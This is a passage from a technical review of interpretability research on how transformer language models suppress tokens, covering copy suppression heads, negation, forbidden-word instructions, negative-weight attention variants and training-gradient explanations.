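The counts are weaker evidence that construction matters more. Many more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "in Asia", so ten strongly raised tokens are more likely to include a match by chance than ten strongly lowered ones. The labelling was also generous, since the annotator's instructions gave "Remaining" as possible evidence for "not biodegradable". A count of prompts with a matching token also doesn't measure how far either effect moves the logits. The interventions can't show which effect matters more either, because they remove the whole attention output, both the part that raises one answer and the part that lowers the other. Removing one part at a time, as McDougall and colleagues did with L10H7, would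 be a better test.

It is also unclear whether the same head raises "solid" and lowers "gas". Zhou and colleagues examined the combined output of all 32 heads in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so different heads could produce the two effects.

Later MLP layers, roughly 17 to 25, seem to turn the constructed representation into specific answers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's output into a small number of active features, and inspected about 50 features for each of 20 prompts. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature raised "Windows" and ".exe". They found interpretable features like this in eight prompts. The tokens that the features lowered were mostly uninterpretable. This is consistent with construction being the stronger process in these layers, although the sample is small.

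Despite these mechanisms, the six models tested gave the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one on only 45–58% of negated prompts, compared with 92–97% of positive ones. Adding the negation shifted the logit difference toward the right answer in at least 95% of prompt pairs, but the shift was often too small to overcome later attention heads that raised the logit of the word's usual associate, such as "frog" for "amphibian".

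Restricting attention from a chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. The researchers chose the best starting layer for each model by its accuracy on the same prompts, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated. They still suggest that many errors with negation come from the model raising the excluded answer too much. In OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts fell early in training and later rose again, much like accuracy on the name task in Pythia, but the researchers didn't trace the components responsible in this experiment.

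### The same heads in opposite tasks

GPT-2 Small's negative heads, which lower a copied answer whether or not it is right, should help when the right answer is the opposite of the one stated. Saraipour and Zhang (2025), in *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, compared two kinds of prompt:

- "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is", where the answer is "true".
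- "Statement A and statement B are opposites. Statement A is true. Statement B is", where the answer is "false".

In the matching task, several heads attend to the earlier "true" and raise its logit, including L9H9, which is a name mover in the name task. L9H7, L10H7 and L11H10 attend to the same word but lower its logit. Mean-ablating L10H7 improved the model's performance on the task.

In the opposite task, removing L10H7 made the model worse. The head still attends to "true" and lowers its logit, but "true" is now the wrong answer, so the head raises the score instead of lowering it.

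Saraipour and Zhang suggest that these negative heads encode the direction of the opposite answer, but their analysis of L10H7's weights supports a simpler explanation, ordinary copy suppression. When the head attends to "true", the tokens it lowers most include "true", "True", "TRUE" and "untrue". The tokens it raises most include "depot", "rink" and "carp", but not "false". The head therefore seems to help "false" only by lowering its main competitor.

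Other components have to make "false" a strong candidate, since it doesn't appear in the prompt. Path patching suggests that MLP layers do much of this, because they matter considerably in the opposite task and hardly at all in the matching one. After the MLP in layer 10, "true" and "false" are both among the top tokens. Largely different components therefore seem to lower the logit of the stated value and raise that of its opposite, unlike in the Sudoku model.

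To test whether these components are sufficient, Saraipour and Zhang built a circuit from the negative heads and the related MLPs. They also applied it to other pairs of opposites:

| Pair | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| true / false | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| good / bad | 2.12 | 1.71 |
| positive / negative | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| correct / incorrect | 0.80 | 0.81 |
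| right / wrong | 1.35 | 1.25 |

The circuit transfers well to three of the four new pairs, if 81% recovery for "good" and "bad" counts as a success, but it recovers only a third of the difference for "positive" and "negative". For the original pair, the study's main text gives a recovery of about 85%, which is inconsistent with the 104% these figures imply. Averages also obscure an asymmetry, since the model often repeats "false" instead of switching to "true" when the prompt states "false".

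Heads with opposite effects in the two tasks also occur in four larger models, including GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-1.7B. But in all of them except Pythia 1.4B, the heads that lower the stated value are no longer the ones that matter most for the opposite task. Llama 3.2 1B preferred the wrong answer on average in both tasks, so its heads are weak evidence of how a model negates successfully.

### Words that a model has been told not to say

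An instruction can also exclude a word that would otherwise be the right answer. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked the chat version of Llama-2 7B to complete sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" while forbidding it to say a particular word. Forbidding "California" instead of a wrong answer such as "Florida" reduced the odds of "California" by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The researchers kept only facts for which the odds fell at least a hundredfold, so this average doesn't apply to facts in general.

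They divided the final residual stream into 1,057 components, made up of 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP layers and the starting vector. Let rᵢ be component i's output when another word is forbidden and rᵢ* its output when the correct answer is forbidden. If L converts a residual stream into the log-odds of the correct answer, the component's effect is the average over prompts of

L(rᵢ* + sum of the other rⱼ) − L(sum of all rⱼ)

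This leaves out any effect through later components. Replacing the 35 most important components together (28 attention heads and 7 MLP layers) suppressed the answer as strongly as replacing all 1,057. The 13B model needed 36 components, and the 70B model needed 34.

Some of the remaining components, however, make the forbidden answer more likely, and the cumulative effect fell sharply when the researchers added the components at the end of the ranking. The 35 components therefore match the whole model's net suppression, after suppressing and opposing components partly cancel out.

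Four examples show how much the heads vary. The OV score in the table compares how attending to a token changes that token's logit with how it changes other tokens' logits, averaged over the vocabulary. A negative score means the head tends to lower the logit of the token it attends to.

| Head | Mean attention to the forbidden word | OV score | Change in the correct answer's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
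| L18H9 | 57% | −2.5 | −57% |
| L31H27 | 0.04% | −0.4 | −13% |
| L19H13 | 8.4% | −0.6 | −0.5% |
| L29H19 | 3.2% | +1.5 | +2% |

L18H9 has the largest effect and looks much like a copy suppression head. L31H27 suppresses the answer but attends very little to the forbidden word, so it must use information that other components have moved. L19H13 attends to the word more and has a more negative OV score, but it hardly affects the answer. Like other tests based only on weights, the OV score doesn't account for what earlier layers add, so it may poorly predict a single head's effect.

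The most important heads attend more to the forbidden word when it is also the correct answer, which is consistent with copy suppression. But when Wang and colleagues took L18H9's query from a prompt that forbade the correct answer and applied it to a different forbidden word, the head's attention stayed closely related to its original value. L18H9 seems to respond partly to whether a word is forbidden, not only to whether it matches the model's prediction. Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain the attention of any suppressing head.

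The comparison also changes both whether "California" is forbidden and whether it appears in the prompt. When the instruction forbids "Florida" instead, a copy suppression head has no earlier "California" to attend to. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from the word's presence rather than the prohibition. A prompt that mentioned "California" without forbidding it would separate the two effects.

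Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, disabled each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct after instructions such as "do not mention sheep". Most heads had almost no effect on the forbidden word's logit, but a few lowered or raised it by up to 4. A change of 4 divides or multiplies the word's odds by about 55.

The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17. Mann and colleagues classified 29.7% of all heads as suppressing and 26.7% as amplifying. Since most heads had effects close to zero, both groups must include many heads with very small effects. Disabling a head measures its total effect, so the experiment shows which heads matter for the forbidden word, but not whether their OV circuits write against it.

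A head's attention to the forbidden word doesn't reliably show which of these effects the head has. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) found in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* that head L14H4 in Llama-3.1-8B attended more to words for a concept when the prompt prohibited the concept than when it asked for it. They did not measure the head's effect on the logits, so the head could be helping the model avoid those words or making them more likely.

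*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared successful and failed attempts to avoid a word. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Failures and successes differed more clearly in the late layers. For prompts that strongly favoured the forbidden word, the MLP in layer 27 raised its logit by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention heads lowered it less in failures. A suppressing head can therefore work as usual and still not prevent the word if later layers raise the word's logit by more than the head lowered it.

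## Why suppression is learned separately from upweighting

A model that scores a second "love" too highly after "All's fair in love and" could correct this by copying the word less strongly. Raising a logit by 3 and then lowering it by 2 gives the same prediction as raising it by 1, so the prediction alone doesn't explain why a separate suppressing head exists. McDougall and colleagues, who traced the behaviour of L10H7, don't know why language models form such heads and call their own theories speculative. Other explanations start from the transformer's design or from how training changes the weights, but few experiments test them directly.

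The main way a head reduces the loss in a trained model can also differ from the reason it formed. For example, L10H7 lowers the scores of related word forms, but McDougall and colleagues point out that it may have formed for another reason and started doing this later. Heads can change roles during training, as some do in Pythia. Measurements on a finished model, such as L10H7's effect on calibration, are therefore weak evidence about why a head formed.

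### Copying heads can't subtract

One explanation is that a copying head can only vary how much it raises a token's logit, because softmax attention weights are never negative and the OV matrix is fixed after training. If full attention to "love" raises its logit by 5, the head can add anything from 0 to 5 by varying its attention. Lowering the logit requires a component with different output weights.

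This limit applies only to how attending to a token affects that token's own logit, so a head can still raise some logits while lowering others, as the Sudoku heads do. Earlier layers also add information at each position, which could in principle reverse the effect in some contexts. GPT-2's neurons have a similar limit because their activation function never goes below about −0.17, but the gated neurons in OLMo-7B don't have this limit.

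A copying head can also add less to a token's logit by attending less to the token. With an attention weight of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the head in this example would add 1 instead of 3. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small have this kind of effect when they steer the name movers' attention away from the wrong name. Subtraction is necessary only if other components have raised the logit so far that it would be too high even if this head added nothing. The copying head's fixed sign doesn't create that need, but it does mean that a different head has to do the subtracting.

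Changing the attention mechanism is one way to test the explanation. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights*, introduced Cog Attention, which allows a head to give a position a negative weight. If pᵢ is the attention score of position i and sᵢ is the sign of that score (+1 or −1), the weight is

wᵢ = sᵢ · exp(|pᵢ|) / sum over all positions j of exp(|pⱼ|)

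If one word has a score of 2 and another has a score of −2, softmax gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02, while Cog Attention gives them 0.5 and −0.5. A Cog Attention head with a copying OV matrix would therefore raise the first word's logit and lower the second's. To ignore a word, this head has to give it a score near zero instead of a very negative one.

Lv and colleagues trained two language models with 141 million parameters, one with softmax attention and one with Cog Attention in all layers except the first and last. They then used path patching on 100 prompts from the name task to find the most influential head in each model. Both heads work by eliminating the repeated name, but they do it differently:

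| | Softmax head | Cog Attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the repeated name | large and positive | negative |
| Weight on the correct name | smaller but positive | close to zero |
| Eigenvalue score of the OV matrix | −0.95 | 0.78 |

The softmax head has an anti-copying OV matrix, so any attention to the correct name also lowers that name's logit. The Cog Attention head can give the repeated name a negative weight and leave the correct name mostly unaffected.

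Lv and colleagues think the second head's eigenvalue score means that its OV matrix copies or deletes less and refines more, because 0.78 is further from the extremes than −0.95. But 0.78 is still strongly positive, which normally indicates a copying head. A simpler interpretation is that the head would otherwise copy the repeated name, but subtracts it by giving it a negative weight. If the fixed-sign explanation is right, this should become possible once weights can be negative.

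The analysis doesn't show that separate suppressing heads become rarer when weights can be negative. It covers one head in each model, and it doesn't test whether the Cog Attention head copies names in other contexts. Testing every head in both models for copying and copy suppression would give a much clearer answer.

The same experiments provide evidence against this explanation, at least for the last layer. When Lv and colleagues used Cog Attention in every layer, the weights in the last layer were almost entirely positive or almost entirely negative. A head with only negative weights is equivalent to an ordinary head with the sign of its OV matrix reversed. The last layer therefore barely used the ability to mix signs, although GPT-2 Small has one of its two main copy suppression heads in its last layer.

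Cog Attention also improved the models' average accuracy on seven language tasks:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Softmax attention | Cog Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 million | 100 billion | 42.98% | 44.35% |
| 600 million | 250 billion | 46.06% | 47.97% |
| 1 billion | 50 billion | 45.52% | 46.21% |

These gains are weak evidence about suppression. A single paraphrase task accounts for about two thirds of the gain at 600 million parameters. At the smallest model size, Lv and colleagues also tested two other mechanisms that can produce negative weights. Differential attention, which subtracts one head's output from another's, scored 43.06%, and centred attention, which subtracts the same amount from every weight so that they add up to zero, scored 42.96%. Neither score differs much from softmax's, so negative weights alone don't seem to be enough to produce the gains. Cog Attention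 also makes the model better at distinguishing very similar contexts, which could account for some of its advantage.

*ZeroS* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on subtractive attention, makes a similar point. A softmax head can only produce a weighted average of the vectors it reads. The paper's method removes the constant part of each weight, which is 1/t for a text of t tokens. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.27, −0.03 and −0.23, so the head can add one token's vector while subtracting another's. The full method also applies learned gates to what remains.

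On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 24.78 to 24.61 in models of about 45 million parameters. The loss fell by only about 0.007. Restoring the constant part raised perplexity to 24.74, so most of the gain seems to depend on removing it. Lu and colleagues didn't test large language models.

The gain may be small because an ordinary layer can already subtract by using a second head with a negative OV matrix. If so, the fixed sign means the model needs an extra head, but it can still do the calculation.

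### Correcting a total that no copying head can read

Another explanation is that only a later component can read the combined prediction. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream and add their outputs to it in parallel, so none can respond to what the others are adding. If several heads copy "love", each may add a reasonable amount while the total is too high.

Suppose two heads in the same layer copy "love" from the same earlier occurrence. Starting from even odds, this evidence should raise the odds of "love" to 3 to 1, or 75%. Each head adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the logit. Adding logits multiplies odds, so the two heads together raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. That would be correct for two independent pieces of evidence of this strength, but both heads used the same occurrence, so the probability should still be 75%.

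Halving both contributions corrects the total, but it makes the prediction too weak whenever only one of the heads is active:

| Approach | Both heads active | Only one active |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 75% | 75% |
| Each head adds 1.10 | 90% | 75% |
| Each head adds 0.55 | 75% | 63% |
| Each head adds 1.10, and a later component subtracts 1.10 when both are active | 75% | 75% |

Weaker copying can still remove much of the avoidable loss. Suppose both heads are active in half of the cases and only one in the other half. If each adds 1.10, the average loss is 0.046 above the lowest possible value. The best single strength for the two heads is about 0.67, which gives 79% when both are active and 66% when one is. This reduces the avoidable loss to 0.012, about a quarter of what it was in this example. Only a component that can distinguish the two cases can remove the rest.

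A later attention head could do this because softmax can act almost like a switch. Suppose its attention score for "love" is four times the logit that earlier heads have given the word, and the rest of its attention goes to the first token, which has a fixed score of 6.6. When one copying head is active, the score for "love" is 4.4 and the word receives 10% of the attention. When both are active, the score is 8.8 and it receives 90%. If full attention to "love" lowers its logit by 1.2, the final probabilities are 73% with one copying head and 75% with both, which are close to correct.

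This example is hypothetical, but experiments support its main premise. L10H7 responds to what the name movers have written, and suppression neurons are most common in the last few layers. But these findings don't show that the earlier components counted the same evidence twice.

A later copying head could also avoid double counting by copying the token less. Similarly, the backup heads in GPT-2 Small attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. But copying less can only prevent a further increase. If the earlier heads have already raised the logit too far, a later component has to subtract from it, which a head that copies the token can't do. The order of computation and the fixed sign together therefore explain separate suppression better than either does alone.

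The arrangement of heads in Pythia 160M fits this explanation less neatly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reproduces a list of the heads in its name circuit from earlier work. The name movers are L8H2, L8H10, L9H4 and L10H7, and there are two copy suppression heads. L9H5 lowers the correct name, as the negative heads in GPT-2 Small do, while L8H9 lowers the wrong one. (L10H7 here is a different head from the one in GPT-2 Small.)

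L9H5 can respond to the two name movers in layer 8, but not to the one in its own layer or the one in layer 10. None of the four comes before L8H9, so it can't respond to any of them, but it could respond to copying in earlier layers or to a signal that the name has occurred twice. Each suppressing head can correct only what earlier components have written, but the explanation doesn't require it to come after all the copying heads.

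Researchers could test whether a component corrects double counting or high scores in general by keeping the total logit of "love" fixed while varying how many copying heads contribute to it. A component that responds only to the total would subtract the same amount each time, whereas one that corrects double counting should subtract more when several heads have used the same evidence. L10H7 might respond differently in these cases because its attention also depends on parts of the name movers' output that are perpendicular to the unembedding direction.

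### Overconfidence, naive copying and tied embeddings

McDougall and colleagues propose three reasons why negative heads might form. They could reduce overconfidence in general, correct naive copying by earlier heads, or cancel a tendency to repeat the current token that arises when a model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Each can explain why L10H7 mostly spares function words, but they suggest different tests:

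| Theory | Why function words would escape suppression | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Their shorter unembedding vectors may lead to less confident predictions | As the head forms, check whether it helps most when a wrong token has a very high probability |
| Naive copying | One occurrence of "the" hardly makes another more likely, so earlier heads have no reason to copy it | Check whether negative heads form at about the same time as copying heads |
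| Tied embeddings | Their shorter vectors give the current token less of an initial boost | Check whether the head mostly attends to the current token early in training |

The overconfidence theory is based on diminishing returns. Raising a token's probability from 95% to 99% reduces the loss by only 0.04 if the token is right, but increases it by 1.61 if the token is wrong. Raising the probability therefore lowers the average loss only if the token is right in more than about 97.5% of such cases. L10H7's effects on entropy and calibration are consistent with this theory, but also with the other theories.

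This theory distinctively predicts that suppression should form where probabilities are very high. On the name task, Pythia 160M gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4% shortly before its main suppressing head became active, so diminishing returns can't have been the problem on those prompts. But the head formed during training on ordinary text, where repeated words may have had much higher probabilities.

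According to the naive copying theory, early heads learn to raise the logits of words that have already occurred without checking whether they fit the next position, and later heads then learn to correct the result. *Copying Before Suppression* reports that copying developed before strong suppression in three Pythia models, which is some of the evidence McDougall and colleagues asked for.

This evidence supports the order that the theory predicts, but the theory doesn't explain why the early heads don't learn to copy less. They may lack information available only in later layers, or several of them may copy the same word at once. In either case, naive copying causes the error, and a later component corrects it because it runs after the copying heads.

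A different source of error, according to the tied-embeddings theory, is that GPT-2 uses the same vector to represent a token in the text and to calculate its logit. If the residual stream contained only the current token's vector, and we ignored LayerNorm, that token's logit would be the squared length of the vector. This is always positive and often large, so the model would tend to predict the current token again unless something corrected for it.

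McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's versions of GPT-2, all of which use tied embeddings. But tied embeddings can't be necessary for copy suppression, because Pythia developed a weaker form without them. Also, in the finished GPT-2 Small, L10H7 attends to tokens that the model predicts rather than to copies of the current token. The head could still have formed because of tied embeddings and changed its function later, so the proposed test requires checkpoints from early in training.

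Dropout is another possible cause, because it might encourage several heads to learn the same copying behaviour. Their combined output could then be too strong when all of them are active. However, Pythia models developed copy suppression heads without dropout, which is evidence against this as a general explanation too.

The weaker suppression in Pythia is compatible with dropout or tied embeddings strengthening the heads. But GPT-2 and Pythia differ in both, and in their training data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. To isolate the effect of dropout, researchers could test every attention head for copy suppression in Stolfo and colleagues' two versions of Pythia 160M, which differ only in dropout.

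### What the gradient does and doesn't decide

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. If z is a token's logit and y is the token that actually came next, the loss for one prediction is

loss = −z_y + ln(sum over all tokens v of exp(z_v))

Differentiating this with respect to the logit of token t gives a simple result:

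change in loss per unit of z_t = q_t − o_t

Here q_t is the probability the model gives to t, and o_t is 1 if t comes next and 0 otherwise. Averaged over similar cases, the gradient is q − p, where p is how often t comes next, so training lowers t's logit when the model's probability for t is too high.

In the earlier example, the model gives "love" a probability of 0.71. If "love" comes next in 30% of such cases, the average gradient on its logit is 0.41. Every component adds to the same logit, so the gradient on each component's contribution is also 0.41 if LayerNorm's scaling stays fixed. This gradient pushes a copying head that adds 3 to add less just as strongly as it pushes a head that adds nothing to start subtracting. The gradient on the logit therefore can't explain why training would produce suppression instead of weaker copying.

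The two changes may still happen at different speeds. A head's effect on the logit of "love" is its attention to the word multiplied by its OV effect, the effect it would have at full attention. The gradient on the OV effect is therefore (q − p) times the attention. This is about 0.25 for a copying head with an attention weight of 0.6, and about 0.02 for a future suppressing head with a weight of 0.05, so weakening the copying head should be the faster correction at first. This is only a tendency, because optimisers such as Adam reduce the difference by rescaling the updates to each weight.

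A new suppressing head also learns slowly at first because its attention and its OV circuit depend on each other for gradient. While the head hardly attends to "love", its OV circuit receives little gradient from the error, and while the OV circuit has almost no effect on the logit, there is little gradient towards attending to the word. This may help explain why the main suppressing head in Pythia 160M was almost inactive when it would have helped the model most, though the calculation doesn't predict that its attention would develop first.

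The argument becomes more favourable to separate suppression when a copying head has to use one strength in many contexts. In the double-counting example, the best common strength for the two heads was 0.67. The probability of "love" is then too high by 0.044 when both are active and too low by 0.088 when only one is. Each head is active together with the other in half of all cases and alone in a quarter, so the average gradient on its strength is

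0.5 × 0.044 − 0.25 × 0.088 = 0

The gradients on each copying head's strength now cancel out, although the prediction is still wrong in both kinds of case. They don't cancel for a later component that is active only when both heads are active, so training still changes that component to lower the logit. As it starts to subtract, training strengthens the copying heads until they reach the full 1.10. If this explanation is right, copying heads should become stronger as suppression develops, which researchers could check using Pythia's checkpoints.

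The same formula suggests why copying comes first. At the start of training, the model gives each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens a probability of about 0.00002. It soon learns how common each word is overall, but a word that has already occurred in a text is usually more likely than normal to occur again. The model therefore gives that word too low a probability, and the gradient acts to raise it. Suppression becomes useful only after copying has made some repeated words too likely.

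This fits one of the two possibilities in *Copying Before Suppression*, that suppression becomes useful only once there is copying to correct. The paper's proposed test, changing how copying develops, would show whether suppression depends on copying, but not why a separate component corrects it. Copying would still come first if training later corrected it by weakening the copying heads instead.

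A more direct test would start from the checkpoint where Pythia 160M's predictions most strongly favor the wrong name, disable the head that later suppresses that name, and continue training. If the copying heads became weaker and the loss on ordinary text was just as low, separate suppression would seem to be only one of several equally good solutions. If another head began suppressing the name instead, that would suggest suppression is difficult to replace.

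### Whether heads are the right units

The apparent separation between copying and suppression may partly reflect how researchers divide the model into components. If one head always added 3 to a logit and another always subtracted 2, we could equally well describe them as one component that adds 1. A single function might also be spread across several heads, with a "suppressing head" being only its most visible part.

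New methods that divide a model's weights differently give this doubt some support. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into many small subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The method looks for a set in which the model needs only a few subcomponents for any given text and the others can be removed in any combination, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible.

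In the second layer of this model, every query and key subcomponent spanned more than one head. One query subcomponent was responsible for much of the attention to recent tokens. Removing it greatly reduced this attention in all the heads that had shown it strongly, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. Several heads share this behaviour, though researchers would normally credit it to the one that shows it most clearly and call that the "previous token head".

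Other functions were concentrated in fewer heads. A query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" had most of its weight in one head and most of the rest in a second. Even the heads that shared the task of attending to recent tokens seemed to read mostly different information from those tokens. The results suggest that heads are imperfect but not arbitrary units.

Bushnaq and colleagues also examined the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When they removed all but six subcomponents, the probability rose to 0.895. Some of the six carry information that the princess is female, and the rest make a pronoun more likely after "lost". But when the researchers partly restored the other subcomponents in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005.

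Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six subcomponents fail to suppress other processes that would predict different words. A more complete set of 150 subcomponents held the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of test. Suppression may therefore be spread over many small parts of the model, which a search for individual suppressing heads would miss. But the experiment doesn't identify which of the 150 suppress rival words, and some may protect the prediction in other ways. The experiment also doesn't involve copy suppression.

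*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses a related method and gets a more familiar result on the name task. It divides all 72 main weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 components and links each one to a pattern in the model's internal vectors, so the division depends on what the model represents as well as on its weights. Without information about the known circuit, the method found components that match the roles of the duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads.

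Cao and colleagues also found connections from an S-inhibition head, L8H6, to the queries of both the name movers and the negative name movers. The negative heads may therefore receive some information about the repeated name directly, as well as through the name movers' prediction. The researchers ranked connections by how well one component's output matches another's input and how often the two are active together. A match makes influence plausible but doesn't show how large it is. They also interpreted the components head by head, so rediscovering the known roles is only partly independent evidence that heads are the right units.

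The new units also have problems. Cao and colleagues point out that a weight matrix can usually be divided in many ways, and that the weights alone aren't enough to determine which division matches the processes the model uses. They also tested whether a language model could pick out, from five examples, the one that didn't belong to a given component. For components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the success rate was 37% in GPT-2 Small, 20% in Gemma 2 2B and 22% in Qwen3 8B. Guessing would give 20%. Cao and colleagues' own method scored between 57% and 68%. They were evaluating a competing method and used only one matrix from each model, but their results are a reason not to treat either set of components as the model's true parts.

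Some of the separation exists however researchers divide the weights. Layers run in a fixed order, so a component in layer 10 can respond to the output of layer 9 but not the reverse. Each head also computes its own attention weights with its own softmax. When the name movers' output changes, L10H7's attention changes too, so the ratio between what they add and what it subtracts isn't fixed. In Pythia, transplanting a single finished suppressing head into an early model reversed the model's average preference for the wrong name, which suggests that the head's function is fairly self-contained.

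Bushnaq and colleagues' method could test the doubt more directly, because it can group subcomponents from different layers that the model tends to use together. In GPT-2 Small, it might group the name movers' copying with L10H7's suppression, which would suggest that they are parts of a single process. If the model often used the copying subcomponents without the suppressing ones, they should remain in separate groups. The test would be most informative on ordinary text, because copying and suppression almost always occur together in the name task.
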